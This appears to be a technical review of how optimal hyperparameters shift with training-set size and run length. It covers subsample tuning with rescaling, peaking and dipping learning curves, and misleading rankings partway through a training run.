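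*On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (2022) reports larger gains from bias-corrected K-fold cross-validation. The squared error of the selected model fell by 6% on one regression dataset with five folds and by 14% on another with three. However, the 6% gain was much smaller than the reported standard deviation.

Krueger and colleagues recommend keeping the mean-loss penalty fixed when comparing configurations on growing subsamples, which seems to contradict the ridge example. In kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves, this means raising the summed-loss penalty in proportion to n. They reason that a fixed mean-loss penalty corresponds to a fixed set of predictors, so each configuration's error settles as the data grow. But this doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In the table, the error for a mean-loss penalty of 1 settles quickly,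 but at a value far above the lowest error.

### Nearest neighbours and leaf sizes

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier assigns a new case to the class that is most common among the k training examples closest to it. Hall, Park and Samworth (2008), in *Choice of neighbor order in nearest-neighbor classification*, derived how its error depends on k. With p features and two classes, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by approximately

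C₁/k + C₂·(k/n)^(4/p).

The first term comes from noise in the vote. The second arises because the k neighbours fill a region whose width grows like (k/n)^(1/p), and the class proportions can change across that region. The sum is lowest when k grows in proportion to n^(4/(p+4)). With 32 times the data, the best k is 16 times larger for one feature, 5.7 times larger for four and 2.4 times larger for twelve.

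A bandwidth tuned on a subsample is too wide for the full data and makes the fitted curve too smooth, whereas keeping an old value of k has the opposite effect. If k stays fixed, the neighbourhood narrows too fast as examples are added, so the predictions are noisier than they need to be. With four features, keeping the k tuned on 1/32 of the data gives an excess error 2.9 times the lowest possible.

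The error of nearest neighbours with a fixed k converges as the training set grows. Hall and colleagues cite a 1968 result by Cover that it approaches its limit relatively quickly, but this limit is higher than R*, the lowest error that any predictor can reach. Krueger and colleagues wrongly cite the method as an exception to the rule that a configuration's error converges, because k = 10 gives quite different predictions with 100 examples and with 10,000.

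Writing k as a share of the data doesn't remove the shift. The best k rises with n, while the best k/n falls.

Decision trees have a similar hyperparameter, the minimum leaf size m, the smallest number of training examples a leaf may contain. A tree that predicts a number uses the average outcome in the leaf, so noise again contributes a squared error proportional to 1/m. To estimate the rest of the error roughly, suppose the tree cuts a single feature into leaves with m examples each. The width of a leaf is then proportional to m/n. Within a leaf, a smooth curve differs from its average by an amount proportional to that width, which adds a squared error proportional to (m/n)². The sum of the two errors is smallest when m is proportional to n^(2/3), so the best leaf size grows about tenfold when the data grows 32-fold.

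Real trees choose their splits using the outcomes, so the exponent of 2/3 is only a rough guide. If the true function consists of a few flat steps, the tree needs only a fixed number of leaves, and the best m can grow in proportion to n. In scikit-learn, m can be set as a count or as a share of the training set, but for a smooth curve, no fixed value of either stays best as n grows. With a fixed count, the noise in each leaf never shrinks. A fixed share of 1% limits the tree to 100 leaves, however many examples there are.

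### A sudden shift

These formulas describe gradual change, but the best value can also jump. Krueger and colleagues built an artificial dataset, called noisy sinc, to produce such a jump. The true curve is a broad central bump with smaller waves beside it, plus a fast ripple about a fifth as high as the bump. The outcomes also contain random noise. They fitted the data with support vector regression, which builds a curve from overlapping bumps. The width of these bumps is a hyperparameter called the kernel width.

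With little data, the best kernel width was around 0.1, which captures the broad shape and smooths over the ripple. With more than 200 examples, the best width was around 0.01, which is narrow enough to follow the ripple.

At the lowest frequency that Krueger and colleagues used, the ripple completes 30 cycles over the range of x. Sixty examples provide only two points per cycle, and the noise's standard deviation is at least half the ripple's height, so a narrow kernel would probably fit mostly noise. With 200 examples there are nearly seven points per cycle, and the ripple should start to show.

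Scaling the width by n^(−1/5) would not account for this shift. It would reduce a width of 0.1 at 100 examples to 0.072 at 500, where the best width is near 0.01. At training sizes below the jump, the subsample contains almost no usable information about the structure that determines the best value at full size.

### Tuning on a subsample and rescaling

When the best value is proportional to a power of the training size, n^(−a), a value tuned on n examples can be rescaled to the full N examples by multiplying it by (n/N)^a. For a bandwidth in one dimension, a = 1/5, so a value tuned on 1/32 of the data should be halved. Hall and colleagues do the same for nearest neighbours. They tune k on random samples containing a fraction r of the data, average the error over many such samples, and multiply the best k by r^(−4/(p+4)), where p is the number of dimensions.

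Barreiro-Ures and colleagues tested the method for kernel smoothing, using many subsamples instead of one. They cross-validated the bandwidth on each subsample, multiplied each result by (n/N)^(1/5) and averaged them. The table shows the mean squared error of this bandwidth divided by that of a bandwidth cross-validated on all 100,000 examples, so values below 1 mean that the subsamples gave the more accurate bandwidth. Each case used 25 subsamples.

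| Examples per subsample | Straight line | Slow wave | Rising line with a fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 examples per subsample, the method was more accurate on all three curves. It was also much faster, because the computing time for cross-validating a bandwidth grows with the square of the number of examples. Running it 25 times on 1,000 examples takes about 1/400 as long as running it once on 100,000. For 100 million examples, Barreiro-Ures and colleagues extrapolated that ordinary cross-validation would take seven years, while using 25 subsamples of about 400,000 would take 16 hours.

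Tuning on less data can give a better bandwidth because cross-validation is a very noisy way to choose one, even on a large dataset. The bandwidth's relative error shrinks only like n^(−1/10), so a thousand times as much data only halves it. Averaging over subsamples removes much of this noise, and the rescaling removes most of the bias that the smaller size introduces. Prediction error usually improves less than the accuracy of the bandwidth, because prediction error changes little near the best bandwidth.

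*Nonparametric 3D map of the IGM using the Lyman-alpha forest* (2014) uses the same remedy to map the gas between galaxies from measurements along many lines of sight. The smoothing value for the full dataset was found by averaging the values chosen on ten random subsets of 1,000 lines and rescaling the average with an exponent of 1/7. This exponent is correct for a smoothing width in three dimensions, since the general rule for p dimensions is 1/(p + 4). If the smoothing value were expressed as a share of the data, the exponent would be 3/7, so the rescaling here too depends on how the hyperparameter is written. The subsets also had to be large enough, because with only 100 or 200 lines, the best-scoring value left too few observations in each neighbourhood to fit the model.

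### When the power law does not yet hold

The n^(−1/5) rule describes large samples and may need a lot of data to become accurate. *Bagging cross-validated bandwidths with application to Big Data* (Barreiro-Ures, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined this for kernel density estimation, which uses smoothing to estimate how often each value occurs. Cross-validation tends to give a bandwidth that is slightly too small. Rescaling from a subsample tends to give one that is too large, because at small n the best bandwidth is wider than the power law implies.

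They calculated the subsample size at which the two biases cancel. Below it, the rescaled bandwidth is too large on average.

| Distribution | Subsample size at which the biases cancel |
|---|---|
| Normal | 88 |
| Logistic (slightly heavier tails) | 596 |
| Two separate peaks | 4,936 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 330,154 |
| "Claw" (five narrow peaks) | more than 10 million |

As with noisy sinc, the claw's fine structure matters only once there is enough data to detect it. Rescaling is therefore least reliable for problems where more data reveals new detail.

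Rescaling can still help below these sizes, because a biased bandwidth with little noise can be more accurate than an unbiased but noisy one. In simulations with 100,000 points and 500 subsamples, the best subsample size for the claw was about 20,000, far below the size at which the biases cancel. The mean squared error of the resulting bandwidth was still 92% lower than with ordinary cross-validation. An overly wide bandwidth can also harm the density estimate less than its size suggests. In one example, an estimate with a bandwidth 2.7 times the best one still showed all five peaks of the claw.

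### When the exponent is unknown

For some learners, the exponent depends on properties of the true function that are unknown in advance. One example is the smoothing spline, which fits a flexible curve by minimising the mean squared error plus a penalty on roughness. *An Asympirical Smoothing Parameters Selection Approach for Smoothing Spline ANOVA Models* (Sun, Zhong and Ma, 2020) reports that the best penalty for the usual cubic spline falls as n^(−4/5) or n^(−4/9), depending on how smooth the true curve is. Someone who tunes on 1% of the data would have to divide the penalty by about 40 in the first case, or about 8 in the second, before training on all of it. Switching to a summed loss doesn't help, because the best penalty then grows with n, also at an unknown rate.

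Sun and colleagues propose two ways to find the exponent. The simpler way is to tune on one subsample, use each candidate exponent to rescale the penalty for a subsample twice as large, and keep the exponent that scores better there. The other is to tune at ten subsample sizes and fit a power law to the results. With 20,000 examples, these sizes range from about 600 to 1,400, so the fitted law must extrapolate far beyond a narrow range. They reduce this risk by restricting the exponent to values that theory allows.

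They also tested setting the penalty to a power of n alone, without any tuning. This was unreliable because the theory gives the rate but not the constant that multiplies it. That constant depends on the noise and the shape of the curve, and the subsample is needed to estimate it.

One test used a dataset of 21,263 superconductors to predict the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. Tuning on all the data took 41 seconds and gave a typical prediction error of 15.5 kelvin. Sun and colleagues' simpler method took 0.03 seconds and gave an error of 15.9 kelvin. Fitting the exponent at ten sizes took 0.8 seconds and gave the same error as the simpler method, but it did better than that method in a simulation with several interacting features.

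An error of δ in the exponent makes the rescaled value wrong by a factor of (N/n)^δ, which is often tolerable. Suppose someone tunes a bandwidth on 1/32 of the data and rescales it with an exponent of 1/7 when the correct one is 1/5. The bandwidth is then 22% too wide, and the estimation error is about 10% above its minimum. Without rescaling, it would be 260% above the minimum.

Whether the penalty is too small or too large can matter more than how far off it is. In the ridge example, dividing the summed-loss penalty by 100 when it should have stayed the same raises the excess error at n = 10,000 by only about 1%, because little regularization is needed at that size. Leaving the mean-loss penalty unchanged when it should have been divided by 100 makes it too large and multiplies the excess error by 25.

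A sensible precaution is to tune at two subsample sizes, check that the best value moves as the power law predicts, and then try a few values around the rescaled one on the full data. The subsample check can't rule out a jump in the best value at larger sizes, and the full-data trials can detect one only if the values tried are widely spaced.

The shift in the best hyperparameter value also affects comparisons between different learners. Viering and Loog advise retuning at every training size when estimating a learning curve, because values tuned once and then fixed can make the curve worse than it needs to be. Fixed values can also make two learners' curves cross. In the ridge example, ordinary least squares has an excess error of 1/n per coefficient. With the mean-loss penalty fixed at 1, ridge regression has the lower error up to 300 examples, and least squares has the lower error beyond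 that. With the best penalty at each size, ridge regression has the lower error throughout.

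## Learning curves with peaks, dips and sudden drops

In the examples so far, each learning curve is monotone, meaning that it falls as the training set grows, and convex, meaning that it falls ever more slowly. Yan and colleagues call a curve with both properties well-behaved, and any other curve ill-behaved. Two kinds of ill-behaved curve can reverse a ranking. Some learners get worse on average with more data, even though many researchers expect more data to help, at least on average, an expectation documented in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022). Other learners learn nothing until the training set reaches a certain size and then improve abruptly.

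### Peaking

In peaking, the error rises to a maximum near a particular training size and then falls again. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through the simplest case, least squares with d = 1,000 independent features. The squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1.

With fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients overall. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, only one set fits, and it has to reproduce the noise as well as the signal. This usually takes very large coefficients. Each example is a vector with a squared length of about 1,000. The first 999 examples span every direction but one, and only about 1 unit of the last example's squared length lies in that remaining direction. Matching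 the last example's noisy outcome therefore takes a large coefficient along that direction. After only 500 examples, about half of a new example's squared length lies in directions the earlier ones don't span, so a much smaller adjustment is enough.

The excess error is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) for n below d  
σ²·d/(n − d) for n above d.

The term 1 − n/d is the part of the signal that the examples don't yet cover, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The noise term grows without limit as n approaches d. Once n exceeds d, the fit no longer passes through every training point, and the noise averages out.

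The table compares least squares with a hypothetical method whose excess error is always 0.25. It also includes ridge regression with a summed-loss penalty of 10, the best value according to the rule in the previous section.

| Training size n | Least squares | Ridge regression | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
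| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The learning curves of least squares and the rival cross three times, at about 790, 950 and 1,040 examples. Someone who compares them on 900 examples would pick least squares, which is the right choice for the full dataset of 10,000, but with 990 examples they would pick the rival, with a regret of about 0.25.

The ridge penalty removes the peak by stopping the coefficients from growing so large, but Viering and Loog warn that the result depends heavily on tuning the penalty well. It is safer to judge an unpenalised linear fit at training sizes well away from the number of features.

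The error of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier equivalent to least squares on the class labels, peaks in the same place. The classifier uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Viering and Loog describe an analysis by Raudys and Duin that splits the error into three parts. With more examples, one part falls because the class means are estimated better, and another falls because the examples cover more directions. The third part comes from estimating the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. Until n reaches d, every new example adds an eigenvalue to estimate. Many are tiny, and the classifier divides by them, so small errors in these estimates greatly worsen its predictions.

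For neural networks, it is harder to identify the training sizes where error peaks. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) shows that with very noisy data, the error can peak where n equals the number of inputs, where it equals the number of parameters, or at both, depending on how nonlinear the network is.

### Dipping

In dipping, error rises beyond some training size and never recovers, even with unlimited data. A data-recording problem can cause it. Suppose the only feature is 0 for class A and 1 for class B, but one B case in a thousand has a missing value, which the database stores as −9,999. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the feature within each class and assigns a new case to the class with the closer average.

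If the training set contains no missing-value code, the averages are 0 and 1. The classifier then gets only the coded cases wrong, which is 0.05% of all cases if the classes are equally common. But one code among fewer than 10,000 B examples pulls B's average below 0. Ordinary B cases are then closer to A's average, and the error jumps to 49.95%. With m training examples per class, the chance of seeing no code is 0.999^m, so the learning curve is

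error = 49.95% − 49.9% × 0.999^m.

The classifier's error rises from 0.5% with 10 examples per class to 4.8% with 100, 32% with 1,000 and almost 50% with 10,000. A second classifier with a steady error of 10% does worse at 100 examples per class but almost 40 percentage points better at 10,000. About nine in ten subsamples with 100 examples per class contain no code, so the first classifier usually looks almost perfect at that size. Repeating the comparison on several subsamples would probably expose the problem.

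This example meets the two conditions for dipping given in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019). The model class doesn't contain the best possible predictor, because no single cut-off separates both the ordinary and the coded B cases from A. The learner also optimises a different measure from the one used to judge it. Class averages minimise squared distance, not the number of mistakes, so training doesn't search for the cut-off at 0.5 that would keep the error at 0.05%. This mismatch is normal in classification because error rates are hard to minimise directly. A learner whose error approaches the lowest possible level as data grow cannot dip.

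Removing the mismatch doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Viering and Loog report that the same 2019 paper contains examples in which a learner minimises squared error on its training data, yet its expected squared error on new data temporarily rises as training data is added. These rises can occur at any training size, so they differ from the peaks described above.

Viering and Loog therefore asked whether maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, always improves with more data if the model is correct. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that it does in several cases, with proofs found by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. One case is a Gaussian distribution with d variables and unknown covariances. Its expected excess log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, is infinite up to d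 + 1 examples, then falls with every additional example, by less each time. The curve for this learner has no later peak or dip, but two such curves from different learners could still cross.

### Phase transitions

A phase transition is a sudden drop in error, often after a long stretch with little or no progress. Viering and Loog construct one with 100 features. The first 99 are noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the last is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. If the labels are 1 and −1, a coefficient of 100 on the last feature and 0 on the others reproduces them exactly.

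With fewer than 100 examples, least squares doesn't find this solution, because it picks the smallest coefficients that fit the labels, and the noise features allow a fit with much smaller ones. Even at 99 examples its error is almost exactly 50%. At 100 examples only the correct coefficients fit, so the error falls to zero. The exact fit at n = d doesn't cause a peak here because the labels contain no noise. A learner with a constant error of 30% ranks above least squares on every subsample of up to 99 examples and below it on every larger one.

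This curve never rises, so it is monotone, but it isn't convex. The drop can't be predicted from the flat part, which is a problem for any method that assumes convex curves. Most theory of phase transitions concerns simple networks in the limit of very many inputs, and Viering and Loog note that theorists expect more gradual changes in practice.

### How common these shapes are

Yan and colleagues used their LCDB 1.1 database to count how often real learning curves take these shapes. To test whether a curve rises, they find the two training sizes between which the average error increases most, and compare the 25 repeats at those sizes in a paired test. Picking the largest of many increases would produce false alarms, so they divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs. A curve measured at 50 training sizes, from 16 to about 1,100 examples, has 1,225 pairs, so the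 increase counts only if its p-value is below 0.00004. The convexity test similarly checks whether any point lies above the straight line between two others.

On 72 curated datasets, without feature scaling, Yan and colleagues classed 14.3% of curves as ill-behaved, with 4.4% peaking and 7.1% dipping. In the final version of the study, which added four newer learners, 14.9% of curves were ill-behaved, with 5.0% peaking and 6.1% dipping.

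Across all 265 datasets, the share of ill-behaved curves ranged by learner from 1.5% for decision trees to 58.1% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel, an S-shaped measure of similarity between examples. In the final version, TabNet, a neural network for tables, reached 74.3%. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of Fisher's discriminant, had 37.7%, and its peaks came at about n = d, as the theory predicts. The survey missed some of these peaks because its curves start at 16 examples and about 15% of the curated datasets have fewer than 16 features.

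The peaks of the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, came from how the program divides the training data into small batches. At certain training sizes, the last batch holds only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 leaves a final batch of one. A subsample of such a size could make the network look worse than it is.

TabNet's curves mostly showed phase transitions at small training sizes. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings don't suit small datasets. TabNet was competitive only on datasets that allowed more than 10,000 training examples, so someone comparing learners on a small subsample would probably reject it even where it does well on the full data.

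Yan and colleagues repeated the survey with scaled features to check whether poor data preparation might explain the ill-behaved curves. They used min-max scaling, which puts every feature between 0 and 1, and standardisation, which gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the percentage of ill-behaved curves on the 72 datasets.

| Learner | No scaling | Min-max | Standardisation |
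|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 65.3 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 29.2 | 19.4 | 6.9 |
| Ridge classifier | 20.8 | 5.6 | 18.1 |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Decision tree | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All learners (first version) | 14.3 | 13.5 | 11.2 |

Scaling the features helped a few learners and made nearest centroid worse. Standardisation removed most of the irregularities in the perceptron's learning curves, including the batch-related peaks. Min-max scaling removed nearly all of those in the ridge classifier's curves, probably because the same penalty acts more strongly when the features are squeezed into a narrow range. Scaling can't help linear discriminant analysis, because its coefficients adjust to cancel any rescaling. The small differences in that row come from numerical error.

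### Why the earlier database gave a different picture

In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) concluded from 20 learners that the large majority of curves were largely "well-behaved". They measured how far curves departed from good behaviour, but did not test how many did so to a statistically significant degree. They also compared only neighbouring anchors, which hides slow deterioration. If the error rises by half a percentage point at each of eight steps, comparing neighbours gives 0.5 points, while comparing all pairs gives 4.

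The older data also made ill-behaved curves harder to find. The anchors were four times sparser, about 12% of the curves were missing, and some datasets were so easy that the curves were already flat at 16 examples. When Yan and colleagues applied their test to the old database, it flagged 8.1% of curves as ill-behaved, not far above the 5% that chance could produce in the worst case.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a statistically significant rise can be too small to matter. Mohr and colleagues also found that violations were much rarer when they ignored training sizes below 256, which is a reason to avoid very small subsamples.

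Every learner in the newer survey ran with its default hyperparameters, and tuning them at each training size might remove many of the bad shapes, as tuning the ridge penalty does for least squares. Yan and colleagues did not test this because the database had already taken 800,000 processor-hours. The survey also covers only classification error rates on tabular data, so its percentages may not hold for images, text or regression.

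The correction for multiple tests is conservative, and a slightly less strict one raises the share of ill-behaved curves to 19%. The original correction is also stricter for some shapes than for others. Every dipping curve must rise somewhere, but with standardised features, the sigmoid support vector machine dipped on 54.2% of datasets and had a significant rise on only 44.4%.

The count of dipping curves also depends on how much data is available. A curve counts as dipping if its error is significantly higher at the last anchor than at an earlier one, even if more data would lower the error again. The curve for least squares with 1,000 features would therefore count as dipping on a dataset that ended at 990 examples.

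## Why rankings partway through a training run can mislead

Another way to save computation is to start several full-length runs, compare them after a fraction of their steps and continue only the best, rather than giving each configuration fewer examples. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the language model Falcon set its learning rate this way, continuing whichever run was ahead just after the start-up phase. But two training curves can change order later in the run, even when shorter runs trained to completion would have ranked the configurations correctly.

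### Checkpoints and finished runs

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Most large runs raise it during a short warm-up and later let it decay towards zero. Under cosine decay to zero, a common choice, the rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is

η_t = ½·η_max·(1 + cos(πt/T)).

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the planned length T affects every step. One eighth of the way through, the learning rate is still 96% of its peak, whereas in a run planned to end at that step it would have decayed to zero. If the model reads each text only once, the checkpoint (the model as saved at that step) and the finished short run have seen the same amount of data, and they differ only because of the schedule.

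*ZEMA* (2026) compares a new optimiser with the standard one, AdamW, in runs of 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It cautions that the results at 0.4 billion tokens are not those of a run that ended there. It adds that this does not affect the comparison between the optimisers, because both follow the same schedule. That holds at 0.4 billion tokens, but their order can still change before the run ends.

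In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. As the learning rate decayed, the curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once. *Survey of Optimizers* suggests this is because one method may lead by tolerating a high rate, while another gains more from the decay. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

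They also found reversals among finished runs, which are true crossings of learning curves. Muon was the best optimiser at up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at about 160. Comparing final checkpoints doesn't prevent this kind of reversal, because the short runs were already complete.

### A noisy quadratic example

Near a minimum, a model's loss resembles a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Take one direction with curvature h, and let m be the average squared distance from the bottom. The excess loss in that direction is ½·h·m. Each training step looks at a small random batch of examples, which shifts the apparent bottom by a random amount with variance σ². With learning rate α, one step changes m to

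(1 − αh)²·m + α²h²σ².

The first term is progress towards the bottom and the second is noise. At a constant learning rate, m settles at αhσ²/(2 − αh), so a larger learning rate leaves more noise.

Suppose there are two directions. The steep one has h = 1, σ² = 1 and an initial excess loss of 0.5. The flat one has h = 0.01, no noise and an initial excess loss of 0.1. For the first 200 steps, one run uses a learning rate of 0.5 and another uses 0.05. Both then switch to 0.02 for the last 100 steps.

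| Excess loss | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200, rate 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Step 200, rate 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Step 300, started at 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Step 300, started at 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.084 |

At step 200 the smaller learning rate has about half the loss of the larger one, but after the decay the larger rate has a quarter of the smaller one's loss. The larger rate has covered most of the distance in the flat direction, which takes many steps, and the decay quickly removes its extra noise in the steep direction. The smaller rate has little noise to remove and is still far from the bottom in the flat direction.

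Waiting longer before comparing would not reveal this. Without a decay, the larger rate's extra noise adds 0.154 to the loss, and reaching the bottom of the flat direction can lower it by only 0.1. The larger rate is ahead very early, by 0.257 to 0.286 at step 10, but only because the smaller rate hasn't yet reached the bottom of the steep direction.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They found that programs that tune the learning rate automatically by looking a limited number of steps ahead choose rates that are far too small.

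One experiment minimised a quadratic loss with 1,000 directions over 250 training steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 63.86 for a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead. The schedule optimised for the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

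Wu and colleagues then tuned decay schedules for a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, looking 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps ahead. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. Error rates differed less, but the schedule tuned for 1,000 steps still gave a noticeably higher test error than those tuned for 5,000 or 20,000.

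The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. In the quadratic model, choosing the best next step is also best in the long run if the gradients contain no noise. The same is true of plain gradient descent if curvature and noise are equal in all directions. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that larger batches, or optimisers that even out the curvature, might make short comparisons more reliable.

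### Warm-up, regularisation, model size and repeated data

The length of the warm-up can also change which run leads. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models with warm-ups of different lengths, each followed by a constant learning rate. At high peak rates, runs with a longer warm-up often started worse and ended better. For a 60-million-parameter model with a peak rate of 0.005, the best warm-up they tested was 768 steps for an 8,000-step run and 30,000 steps for a 128,000-step run.

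One explanation is the noise from random batches. When a step corrects an error in a steep direction, this noise moves some of the error into flat directions, and larger steps move more. Warm-up slows progress in the steep directions but leaves less error in the flat ones, where error lasts much longer. In Topollai and Choromanska's two-direction example, the run with warm-up has the higher loss until step 25, then settles at about a quarter of the other run's loss. Limiting every candidate to a short warm-up can therefore make a good high learning rate look bad.

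Regularisation can also slow early progress and help later. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network at each step. This makes training harder from the start but may reduce overfitting only after several passes through the data.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can have the opposite effect. Under AdamW, the weights are roughly an average of recent updates over 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. Stronger weight decay shortens this averaging period. Bergsma and colleagues found that at a constant learning rate, a shorter period speeds up early progress, and their analysis implies that the loss then levels off at a higher value because the average is noisier. Wen and colleagues likewise show a run in which a changed weight decay made the loss fall faster at first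 and then plateau. An early comparison may therefore select too little dropout but too much weight decay.

Larger models often need more steps because developers train them on more data. In Bergsma and colleagues' Celerity family, at 20 tokens per parameter, the 300-million-parameter model takes about 4,200 steps and the 3.9-billion-parameter model about 14,200. When the smaller model finishes, the larger one's learning rate is still about 70% of its peak. Comparing them at that step understates what the larger model will achieve, even though larger language models usually learn more from each token. Comparing them after the same share of training is fairer. Bergsma and colleagues found that when models have the same schedule, tokens per parameter and relative length of memory, their loss curves nearly coincide once each is divided by its final loss.

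Repeated passes through the data can also change the ranking. During the first epoch every example is new to the model, so it can't have memorised any of them. In later epochs, a flexible network may keep lowering its training loss while its error on new data rises. It can therefore lead after one epoch and later lose to a smaller or more strongly regularised network, which a comparison after one epoch can't predict.

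### The best learning rate falls as runs get longer

Giving every short run its own complete schedule removes the errors caused by a missing decay, but the best learning rate still depends on the run's length. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) measured this in more than 250 runs, on 25 billion to 800 billion tokens. Each run had a full cosine schedule, and the main experiments all used the same batch size. For a model with 350 million parameters, the best peak learning rate fell from about 0.0006 at 50 billion tokens to 0.00024 at 400 billion.

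They fitted a power law in which the best rate is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens.

| Parameters | β | Best rate after a tenfold increase in tokens, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 20% |
| 125 million | 0.65 | 22% |
| 350 million | 0.38 | 42% |
| 760 million | 0.32 | 48% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.32 | 48% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.42 | 38% |

A joint fit to the three largest models gave an exponent of 0.32, which Bjorck and colleagues recommend for models of at least 760 million parameters. The best learning rate also falls when the extra tokens are repeats. When the smallest model was trained for one, two or four passes over 25 billion distinct tokens, its best rate followed the same power law as with fresh text.

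This effect has a different cause from short-horizon bias, which makes small rates look too good. A missing decay favours small rates, whereas a complete but short run favours large ones, because a small rate has too little time to make progress. Both effects appear in the noisy quadratic. If the first phase lasts 5,000 steps instead of 200, the smaller rate wins after the decay, by 0.0058 to 0.0079. By then it has nearly reached the bottom of the flat direction, so its lower noise decides the result.

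Several later measurements agree with 0.32. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found the same exponent for a 208-million-parameter model trained with a different kind of optimiser on 10 billion to 166 billion tokens. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.35 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so the decline doesn't depend on the cosine schedule.

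Other papers have found a steeper decline. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports an exponent of about 0.5. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls 0.5 too large and uses one third, while noting that no well-tested theory predicts the right value. The disagreement matters over long extrapolations. With 100 times as many tokens, an exponent of 0.5 divides the learning rate by 10, and one of 0.32 divides it by 4.4.

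Some studies report that the best learning rate rises with the amount of data, D. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that this can happen when the batch size grows with the data, because larger batches support larger learning rates. In StepLaw, the best rate grew as D^0.307 while the batch size grew as D^0.571. But the theory predicts a rising rate only if the batch size grows faster than D^0.75, so in its standard form it doesn't explain StepLaw's result. Exponents from different studies are comparable only if the batch size follows the same rule in each.

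The power law may fail at larger scales. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, found that the best learning rate declines more slowly as runs get longer, so extrapolating from short runs gives too small a rate. For a 707-million-parameter model, they predicted the best rate at 100 billion tokens from the best rates at 5 billion and 8 billion. With the predicted rate, the model needed about 17% more training compute to match the best result. The extra compute fell to 1.2% when the longer of the two runs had about 33 billion tokens. It was also 1.2% when they used the 5-billion and 8-billion-token runs but extrapolated the effective learning rate, which measures how much each step changes the direction of the weights.

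A badly chosen learning rate doesn't always raise the loss much. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-1 at 2.6 times the best learning rate, and that this raised its loss by at most 0.027.

### When early rankings work

Despite these problems, very early comparisons can be good enough. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4 regression and 13 classification tasks in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. For each task, they drew 200 random configurations of fully connected networks, trained each for one epoch, and trained the best three for the full 100 epochs. This takes 500 epochs in total, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 fully.

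One study compared judging configurations after a single epoch with full training, a version of successive halving and two methods that extrapolate training curves. Using a single epoch often led to little or no loss of accuracy. On at least four of the classification tasks, however, the final difference in performance was statistically significant.

Egele and colleagues also varied the number of epochs before the cut from 1 to 100, keeping it the same for every configuration. They scored each method by how much of the known range of trade-offs between training time and accuracy it covered. The fixed cut scored highest on 16 of the 17 tasks, with scores between 0.86 and 1, which is a strong result for such a simple rule. The comparison somewhat favours it, though, because it had 100 settings to cover that range, while successive halving had eight and each extrapolation method had five.

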